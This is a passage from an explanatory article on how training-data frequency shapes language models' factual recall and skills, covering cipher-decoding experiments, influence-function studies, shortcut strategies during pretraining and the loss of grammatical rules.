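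Thinking improved recall most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, which reduced the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues rule out lucky hits from more varied guesses as the main reason thinking helps models trained to think, because those models also became more consistent across the eight attempts. The results for Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason, did fit that explanation. They produced at least one right answer more often, but got all or nearly all eight right less often.

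Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the improvement. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler, close to the 27.9% with the model's own reasoning. Adding more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which it made the results worse.

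The second reason is that recalling related facts helps the model reach the answer. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the related facts from this kind of reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again named Birendra, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead. Across the whole test, lists of facts helped clearly more than filler of similar length.

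This also means that a false fact in the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, they found a smaller effect.

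More thinking does not always help. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models barely changed how often they produced the right price, score or lottery number. Thinking may have helped more in the Wikipedia test because of the kind of fact involved. Listing kings in order can help a model recall the next one, but few related facts would help it recall a particular night's basketball score. Much of the benefit in the Wikipedia test could also have come from the first stretch of thinking, in which case raising the effort further would add little.

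Models may also not use their reasoning as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and found that their default reasoning did not produce their best recall. Explicitly telling the models to think step by step, which is unnecessary in mathematics, improved their recall, and reinforcement learning on trivia questions improved it further.

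### Recall lost after pretraining

Some recall failures may begin in post-training. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base models with the assistants made from them. In one test, each model gave the areas of 100 places and lakes several times, and an answer counted as right if it was within 5%. Gemma 3 27B's most frequent answer was right in 88% of cases for the base version and 59% for the assistant version. The assistant did no better when it received the same unfinished sentences as the base model, so the chat format was not the cause.

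The base model gave the right area in at least one of its answers in 95% of cases, and the assistant did so in 69%. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the assistant had forgotten facts, though a handful of attempts is too few to tell a lost fact from one the model has become very unlikely to produce. The size of the loss depends on the post-training. For Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, accuracy fell only from 72% to 64%.

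The way a system picks tokens can also hide stored facts. Badhe and colleagues note that many systems discard the least probable tokens before picking one, which can remove the right answer to a question about something rare. A base model may therefore be able to produce a fact that the finished assistant never does, and some of the 23% of facts that Gemma 3 27B seemed not to have encoded could be such facts.

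## Common and rare versions of the same task

Unlike a collection of facts, a skill can be a single procedure that covers every case. A person who can decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can also do it by moving each letter back 12. But in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4, when it had to answer without writing out any working, decoded about half the messages with a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% of those with a shift of 12.

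Their explanation is that GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting internet text, in which a shift of 13 is much more common. They distinguish two ways in which that text could affect accuracy on a task with only one right answer. One is task frequency, which here means how often a particular version of a task appears. The other is output probability, or how likely the right answer would be in ordinary writing. Researchers can vary the two separately, because a message in a common cipher can still say something very unlikely.

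### One message, two shifts

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular on online forums, where people use it to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want them. A shift of 12 has no such use, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is over 100 times rarer in internet text.

"Dante" becomes QNAGR with a shift of 13 and PMZFQ with a shift of 12. Decoding either one means numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtracting the shift, and adding 26 to any result below 1.

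| Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|
| Q: 17 − 13 = 4 | P: 16 − 12 = 4 | D |
| N: 14 − 13 = 1 | M: 13 − 12 = 1 | A |
| A: 1 − 13 + 26 = 14 | Z: 26 − 12 = 14 | N |
| G: 7 − 13 + 26 = 20 | F: 6 − 12 + 26 = 20 | T |
| R: 18 − 13 = 5 | Q: 17 − 12 = 5 | E |

The procedure is the same for both shifts, and here the rarer one needs one fewer wrap around the alphabet. Because 13 is half of 26, shifting a letter 13 places forward or back gives the same result, so a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer with rot-13. But this advantage can't explain the overall pattern, because GPT-4 did even better with shifts of 1 and 3, where the direction matters.

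### Five tasks in two versions

For every shift from 1 to 25, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences to decode, along with the size of the shift and one solved example. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about 51% with a shift of 13 (rot-13), and less than 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with rot-13 and none with any other shift. Explanations of the cipher often use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest, and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

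A model with a general procedure for shifting letters should not succeed at shifts of 1 and 3 but fail at a shift of 2. Four other tasks showed the same kind of gap. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Convert English into a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |
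| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay". The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead. The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

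Some of the rare versions may be harder for reasons other than rarity. For example, a model processes words as tokens, so it might have more trouble finding a word's second letter than its first. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of single-token words, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. GPT-4 may also have memorised some pairs of temperatures that fit the temperature formula, much as earlier models did better on multiplication with common numbers.

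The sorting and Pig Latin tests include better controls. In C4, a public corpus of web pages, the phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "in reverse alphabetical order". For numbers, "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order". GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, with 80% accuracy in descending order and 82% in ascending order, so sorting backwards is not a problem in itself.

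Pig Latin has several real variants, which differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the variant's frequency, from 23% on the rarest to 42% on the most common. Adding "hay" to a word seems no harder than adding "way", so frequency is the most plausible cause of this difference.

### How good are the frequency estimates?

OpenAI has not published its training data, so McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a substitute. For shift ciphers, they searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", then manually removed irrelevant results, such as pages about a gene called ROT2. They counted each document once, whether or not it contained any coded text.

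They had also tried searching for coded words directly, but too many of these had other meanings. With a shift of 25, for example, "stop" becomes "rsno", which is also the abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

The C4 counts measure how often people mention a version of a task, but a model probably learns more from worked examples. Applying the counts to GPT-4 also means assuming that C4 resembles OpenAI's training data. They are good enough to show that rot-13 is far more common than a shift of 12, since only an enormous error could reverse a hundredfold difference. They are less useful for ranking the common shifts. Rot-13 is by far the most frequent in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3.

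McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents, because rot-13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers. One explanation might also teach a model more than several forum posts, because an explanation usually shows a message next to its coded version, while a forum post that hides a hint probably leaves out the plain text.

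### Likely and unlikely answers

To test output probability, the researchers kept the cipher the same and changed the sentences. They started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to make a less likely set of grammatical but odd sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled most of the words in the odd sentences to make a third, very unlikely set.

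GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences in rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy was also lower on shuffled sentences when it reversed the order of words (53%, down from 97%) and when it translated Pig Latin into English (28%, down from 83%). The effect was smaller for acronyms, where it got 76% right when the answer was a common word and 67% when it was a rare one.

Bayes' rule explains why the probability of an answer can matter even when only one answer is correct:

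P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, a wrong answer that is very likely as ordinary text can score higher than the right one.

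Suppose a sentence about building a bridge ends in "gurve bjy", which is rot-13 for "their owl". A model with a rough grasp of the cipher might treat "bjy" as ten times more likely to stand for "owl" than for "own". If "own" is 10,000 times more likely than "owl" to end that sentence, the odds still favor "own" by 1,000 to 1.

GPT-4 made this mistake. When the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, both models produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and its errors there were wilder. One answer began "To be or not to be". The formula predicts such answers when the coded text provides almost no usable evidence, although McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model calculates these probabilities.

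The probability of the input had a weaker effect. GPT-4 correctly converted 21% of likely English sentences into rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones. People may also make some of these errors, since readers often correct an odd word without noticing. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less sensitive to probability than the models were, but they did not give people the same tests.

GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not help identify these weak spots. The researchers asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, including messages with a shift of 10. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), it rated every question 1.

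### A model trained to reason

All these tests required an immediate answer. When the researchers let GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step, it decoded more messages, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated many of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the original questions, it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

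Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It now sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they compared shifts of 13 and 12 on less likely sentences, and the model again did better with the shift of 13.

OpenAI did not show users the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. The model used far more reasoning tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three tasks, the token counts were almost identical. A rare task can therefore require more reasoning without making the answers worse, and accuracy alone would not show this difference.

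Reasoning nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks, but output probability still had a large effect. In the shift cipher test, o1-preview got 92% right when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. This 45-point gap is wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1-preview was much more accurate overall.

McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may favour likely text as it writes each step of its reasoning, or it may favour a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible. They suggest that running code could solve the problem, since a program that shifts letters works equally well on any text. Models can now routinely run code, and a model that writes a correct decoding program only has to copy its output.

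### Historical ciphers in 2026

Much newer models have solved ciphers far harder than a shift of 12. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that in September 2026, the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter that Napoleon's stepson had sent to a French marshal in 1809. The model decoded it in six hours.

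This was one of dozens of new solutions. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an October AFP report, people had used AI since mid-September to solve most of the ciphers on a well-known online list. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains the list, called 2026 a turning point for the field. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also helped decode two messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, in part by reproducing how the machine worked.

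The researchers told the model the rule in the shift cipher tests, but here the model had to find the key itself, and it could not have memorised the answer because nobody had published it. A model can therefore solve a problem whose solution never appeared in its training text, and the poor results of 2023 do not indicate what current models can do with an unfamiliar code.

These successes are much weaker evidence about task frequency. The particular keys were unknown, but the methods for breaking old ciphers and the design of Enigma are well documented. A test of whether frequency still matters would need to compare familiar and obscure types of cipher that are equally difficult, and count failures as well as successes. News reports mostly cover successes and rarely show how much extra reasoning a rare type of cipher required.

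They also don't test the effect of output probability, because the right answer was always meaningful text. Church told Live Science there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent output. This is a good reason to trust his solution, but it also means a preference for likely text would have helped the model. A message of shuffled words would remove that help. It would also make the cipher much harder for a human codebreaker, who relies on the same clue, so a fair test would have to give the model the key.

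Relying on plausible output is risky with very short ciphers, because the less coded text there is, the more wrong keys will produce something readable. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, which he attributed to AI being good at "searching and testing". The tester at Vals AI, which ran the attempt, had told the model to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers. But this cipher is only two lines long, and a reader of Schneier's blog soon linked to a document disputing the solution.

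Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. The lack of data could mean that models have trained on too little text about that type of cipher, which would be a frequency effect. It could also mean that too little of the coded message survives, which would make the cipher hard for anyone to solve.

### General procedures in the training text

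The cipher tests show that a model's skill can depend on whether it is given a common version of a task. But when a model does have a reliable skill, it seems to have learned it from text that demonstrates the procedure rather than text that contains the answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that influenced individual answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

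They used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document were missing from the training text. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each document, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. They estimated the influence of 5 million documents on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, linear equations, and finding the slope of a line between two points.

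The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents with answers to individual steps, but they were not among the most influential.

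The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. One was a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points. For the larger model, documents explaining how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions, as one would expect if a page that helps answer one factual question doesn't help with an unrelated one.

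The two studies selected their tasks in opposite ways, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with GPT-4's failure to shift letters by 2. Ruis and colleagues used only problem types a model could solve at least 80% of the time, so they were likely to find skills the model had already learned in a general form. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes. The influence that documents shared across questions was also mostly limited to a single task. For example, documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations. A model may therefore need enough examples of each kind of procedure, even if it doesn't need an example for every pair of numbers.

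The study's main weakness is that its 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are a small sample of the training text. The models might depend on a few rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also ignored the influence of post-training, and they say their results don't rule out memorised answers in other cases.

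### Frequency without memorised answers

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied the same difference between facts and skills by counting phrases. They paired phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer, and calculated how often the answer phrase appeared in the same documents as the question phrase. If "Dante" appeared 1,000 times in a corpus and shared 200 documents with "Florence", the probability of "Florence" given "Dante" would be 0.2.

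They then checked whether the phrases with higher probabilities by this count also had higher probabilities under the model. They call the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities "distributional memorization". A high value means the model's probabilities closely follow the corpus statistics, even if the model never repeats a whole passage.

For the Pythia models, the correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and fell as the models got larger. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

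Once the models were large enough, performance on all four tasks nevertheless tended to rise with the number of matching phrase pairs. This was clearest in translation, where the models did better when the corpus contained more matching pairs for a language, but the probabilities they gave to particular translations did not follow the counts. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appeared together in the corpus. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to translate from the relevant text instead of reproducing its statistics. If so, seeing more examples can improve a model's skill by giving it practice, as well as by supplying answers.

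The result for mathematics is much less informative because the Pythia models got under 5% of the GSM8K problems right. The researchers therefore measured how closely the models' working resembled a correct solution. They found a weak link between the corpus and this working, but that doesn't show how a competent model solves such problems.

Neither study changed the pretraining text, so neither shows whether the procedural documents caused the skill. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tests this more directly. Its models were pretrained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain procedures but no facts about the world. This training improved the models' later performance on algorithmic tasks, but different types of sequence improved different abilities. A model can therefore apply a procedure to new problems,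 but the problems it can solve still depend on the procedures it was trained on.

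## Frequent patterns that replace or drive out a correct rule

Text from which a model can learn a procedure usually also contains simpler patterns that give the right answer some of the time. To pick the larger of two countries, for example, a model could compare their areas or name the one that appears more often in the text. Two studies from 2026 followed this kind of competition through pretraining. The models that Chan and colleagues trained relied on easier strategies first, and some never learned the correct one. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a small model that learned a rule of English and then stopped following it, although its training text still contained examples of the rule.

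### Identifying a model's strategy

Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining corpus and Brazil only 67.3 million. If a model is asked whether France or Brazil is larger and picks France, it may be choosing the more frequent name or the one that comes first in the question. Asking again with Brazil first helps to separate the two, because a model that goes by frequency will still pick France, while one that goes by position will switch to Brazil.

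A single pair of countries proves little, so Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders at each checkpoint. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, to the model's answers:

P(model picks the first country) = σ(b + w₁ log(c₁/c₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of times the two names have appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the countries' areas, and σ turns any number into a probability. The fitted values of b, w₁ and w₂ are those that best reproduce the model's choices, including the wrong ones. With France first, log(c₁/c₂) is positive and log(v₁/v₂) is negative, so a large w₁ pushes the prediction towards France and a large w₂ pushes it towards Brazil. The constant b captures any preference for the first or last name, since everything else about a pair cancels out across the two orders.

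The researchers measured how much each strategy matters by removing one feature at a time and recording how far the regression's accuracy fell. If the regression predicts 85% of the model's choices with all three features and 67% without the areas, the areas have a "drop-one accuracy" of 18 percentage points. A phase is a stretch of training in which one feature has the largest drop.

Larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62), so each feature can partly stand in for the other. The effect of removing either one may therefore understate its importance. The correlation also makes frequency a useful shortcut, because picking the more common name is right more often than guessing.

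### How many examples the correct strategy needs

Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on two passes over about a billion tokens. Models this small did not learn to compare countries from natural text alone, so the researchers replaced a small share of the text with sentences stating which of two countries has the larger area.

In all four mixtures, the preference for frequent names peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 of 7,560. After that, the results depended on the share of comparison sentences.

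| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens of them in each pass | Strategy after the frequency phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Position for a while, then the correct answer from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | The correct answer, within the first 1,000 steps |

The minimum share needed to learn the task in this setup therefore lies between 0.01% and 0.1%. If a comparison sentence takes about 20 tokens, 0.01% of the text is roughly 5,000 sentences, far fewer than the 23,220 possible pairs of countries. Chan and colleagues link the failure at 0.01% to the thresholds for learning rare facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues had also found such a threshold for a skill, calculating the slope of a line. When they mixed worked examples into web text, small models went abruptly from failure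 to success as the share of examples rose.

Memorising individual country pairs does not explain the correct answers. Chan and colleagues trained another model on the 1% mixture but left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences. Late in training, its choices followed the true areas about as closely on the omitted pairs as on the others. The model might still have learned a ranking of countries by combining the comparisons it saw. In that case it would have learned to compare countries, but not to use areas it had picked up from natural text.

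### Making every country equally common

The early preference for frequent names could come from the uneven frequencies in the text, or models might develop it regardless of their data. To find out, Chan and colleagues selected natural text in which every country appeared about equally often. They also evened out the comparison sentences, which made up 0.1% of the text. In the original mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. After both changes, the ratio was 11.

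The frequency phase became much weaker when the natural text was even, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were even too. The correct strategy appeared earliest and became strongest when both were even. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is evidence of cause and effect.

Results were similar for a second task, comparing countries' economic output. On a third task, deciding which of two people was born more recently, the comparison sentences mattered more, and evening them out weakened the frequency phase. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because people appear much less often than countries in natural text. The most common person had 9,598 mentions and the most common country had 165,998, so the comparison sentences made up a larger share of the text the model saw about each person.

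The main problem with this experiment is that evening out the countries also changes the subject matter. The selection might drop passages about United States politics and add passages about tropical fruit in Madagascar. Chan and colleagues did not control for this, so some of the effect may come from the different topics.

With natural frequencies, some preference for common names remained late in training, and the models were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more common one. A shortcut can therefore keep affecting answers after the model has learned a better method.

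### The same order in larger models

Four OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on natural text without added comparison sentences. Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints of each. All four went through a brief frequency phase and then a position phase, but only the two largest went on to learn the task.

| Model | Correct strategy appears after | Accuracy on country areas at the last checkpoint |
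|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | never | 61% |
| OLMo-2 7B | never | 65% |
| OLMo-2 13B | about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| OLMo-2 32B | about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% at both its first and last public checkpoints, although what mattered most shifted from the frequency of the names to their position. Someone who tested only the first checkpoint might have concluded that the model already knew something about countries' areas.

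Questions that ask for the smaller item help rule out that interpretation, because the more common name is usually the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, including films by box office takings and universities by founding year. Each comparison had one version that asked for the larger item and one that asked for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest feature in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The model favoured common names even where this made it less accurate.

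The position phase could be just as crude. After 84 billion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model was asked which of two people was born more recently. For 72.5% of pairs, it chose whoever was named second, in both orders of the names. Not every comparison went through all three phases, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the same sequence.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how hard each strategy is to learn. A model can learn how frequent a name is from simple word counts. A preference based on position requires some use of the question's structure, and a correct comparison requires facts about both items. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found highly consistent changes in behaviour over pretraining in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which also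 suggests that models develop in a regular order. But the OLMo-2 results are only correlational, since nobody retrained those models on different data.

Shortcuts also affect finished models that know the relevant facts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare rivers, buildings, cities and other things, and separately asked for the length, height or population of each. The models would have been more accurate if their comparisons had always matched the numbers they gave. To separate the shortcuts from knowledge, the researchers picked questions on which each shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time. In every model, the order of the items in the question had a larger effect than any other shortcut. Popularity, measured by page views, had a smaller but consistent effect. Models were roughly 10% to 25% more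 likely to be right when the more popular item was also the larger one.

Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their own numbers more when those numbers were accurate, but the smaller models did not. Letting Qwen3 models think before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points but did not remove the inconsistency. Lehmann and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found cases where the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce numbers to justify it.

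### A pronoun rule that disappears

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, models usually learned the correct strategy last. Li and Sreedhar describe a model that learned the correct rule early but later replaced it with a more frequent pattern.

One test compared the probabilities that a language model assigned to "she" and "he" after the words "Sue cried because". "She" matches the name, but "he" is more common in the corpus as a whole. The control was "Tom cried because", where "he" matches the name and is also the more common pronoun.

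The model had 11.5 million parameters and trained on filtered web text for 4,400 steps, or about 290 million tokens. In one run, it got 94% of the test items with girls' names right at step 925 but almost none by step 3,500, although the mixture of training text had not changed. Random guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means the model almost always preferred "he" after a girl's name. It still scored 100% on the control items with boys' names, which means that it could still predict that a pronoun should follow.

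The test had only 12 items with girls' names, so each one is worth about 8 points, but scores rose and fell in the same way on 864 new items. Li and Sreedhar also trained the model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories in which girls' names and "she" often appear close together. All nine runs on TinyStories kept the rule, while none of the nine runs on web text did, though one came close.

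To follow the competition in more detail, the researchers measured the average difference in log probability between the two pronouns after a girl's name:

margin = average of [log P(she) − log P(he)]

A margin of zero means the pronouns are equally likely on average. With the most training data, the final margin was +3.68 on TinyStories, which makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he", and −0.52 on web text, which makes "she" about 0.6 times as likely. In the two web runs where the measure was reliable, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the fall in accuracy. The model's overall loss showed no sign of the change.

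Li and Sreedhar call this displacement, meaning that a stronger pattern outcompetes the rule. The rule itself also seems to be at least partly lost. At the end of training, a simple classifier used the model's activations at the point where it predicts the pronoun to tell girls' names from boys' names. It was right 96% of the time for the model trained on TinyStories, but only 56% of the time for the one trained on web text, barely better than chance. The web-text model was no longer carrying the name's gender to that point, at least in a form this classifier could detect.

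Models can also lose more general abilities as training continues. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to use examples in its prompt, then switched to relying more on information stored in its parameters. The two strategies shared some internal components, and the slow growth of the later one helped the earlier one emerge. One strategy may therefore help another develop before replacing it.

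### Changing "an" to "a"

TinyStories and web text differ in many ways besides how often "she" follows a girl's name, so comparing them can't show that this frequency determines whether a model keeps the rule. Li and Sreedhar avoided this problem by editing a single corpus. They used a different rule, that "an" replaces "a" before a vowel sound, as in "an apple".

The unedited TinyStories corpus has 485,862 cases of "an" before a word that begins with a vowel and 20,731 cases of "a" before such a word. The support ratio is the number of cases that follow a rule divided by the number that go against it, here 23.4. The researchers changed a random share p of the "an" cases to "a" and left everything else alone. Each change removes one case that follows the rule and adds one that breaks it, so with S cases for the rule and C against it at the start, the new ratio is:

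support ratio = (1 − p)S / (C + pS)

Changing half the cases leaves about 243,000 that follow the rule and raises the number that break it to 264,000, a ratio of 0.92. The researchers trained three models on each version of the corpus and tested whether they preferred "an" where standard English requires it.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Cases for the rule | Cases against it | Support ratio | Mean accuracy |
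|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 486,000 | 21,000 | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 243,000 | 264,000 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 162,000 | 345,000 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 121,000 | 385,000 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 49,000 | 458,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 507,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

Mean accuracy fell at every step, but individual runs varied a lot. With three quarters of the cases changed, their accuracies were 13%, 28% and 47%. Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within 5 points of the original, so the edits had not damaged the models in general.

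An earlier experiment on the pronoun rule supports the same conclusion. When Li and Sreedhar changed pronouns after girls' names in TinyStories until about as many cases broke the rule as followed it, the margin fell from +3.68 to +0.27. When they changed all of them, it fell to −2.99 and all three models lost the rule.

The models in the article experiment arguably learned their training text correctly. In a corpus where "a apple" is nine times as common as "an apple", a good next-word predictor should favor "a". The low scores measure departure from standard English, not a failure to learn from the text. Talk of destroying a rule therefore overstates the result, but the ratio still matters because a good predictor's output depends on it.

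### Why the ratio can matter more than the count

The corpus with 90% of the cases changed still contained about 49,000 correct examples of "an", and the models got 13% right. That is far more examples than a rare fact has, but pretraining teaches a model to match the proportions in its text. If "an" follows the rule 49,000 times and "a" breaks it 458,000 times, the best prediction gives "an" a probability of about 10%. Multiplying both counts by ten would not change that probability. A fact such as Dante's birthplace rarely has this problem, because few documents name a different city. Competing evidence is more likely to matter for a norm, because people write about breaking norms as well as keeping them.

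The article experiment doesn't separate the ratio from the count, because every edit lowered the number of correct examples and raised the number of incorrect ones. An older study, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021), does separate them. It tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, matched verbs to their subjects, as in "the section adds" and "the sections add".

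BERT made more mistakes when the wrong form of the verb was the more common one. For example, "combat" appeared 102 times as often in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In artificial sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one.

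To test for cause and effect, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training data, then put some back in controlled numbers. They kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other became more common. The count mattered too. In a version where both forms appeared equally often, errors fell steadily as each form's count rose from 1 to 10,000.

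The two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a verb was singular or plural. The probe did better on verbs with more examples, so a higher count helps partly because the model learns whether the verb is singular or plural. But the probe did no worse when the competing form was more common. BERT still had the information and produced the more common form anyway, whereas the pronoun model had mostly lost the information about the name.

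Contradicting a rule also does more harm than leaving out examples of it. *Under the Influence* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers removed a grammatical construction from the training text. In one, by Misra and Mahowald, models still learned to handle phrases such as "a beautiful five days" without seeing any direct examples, because related phrases remained. In another experiment, however, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

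The models shifted gradually from "an" toward "a", whereas a perfect predictor that had to choose one article would switch at a ratio of 1, as soon as "a" became more common. At a ratio of 0.92 the models still chose "an" two thirds of the time, and at 0.47 about half the time.

Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested a theory of how children learn rules. Under this theory, a rule over N different items can survive up to N/ln N exceptions. For 16 sentences the limit is 5.77, and an earlier study had found that 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented sentences that followed or broke a similar rule. Here too, accuracy fell steadily as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at the predicted limit. The models also needed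 thousands of sentences, whereas infants had needed fewer than ten.

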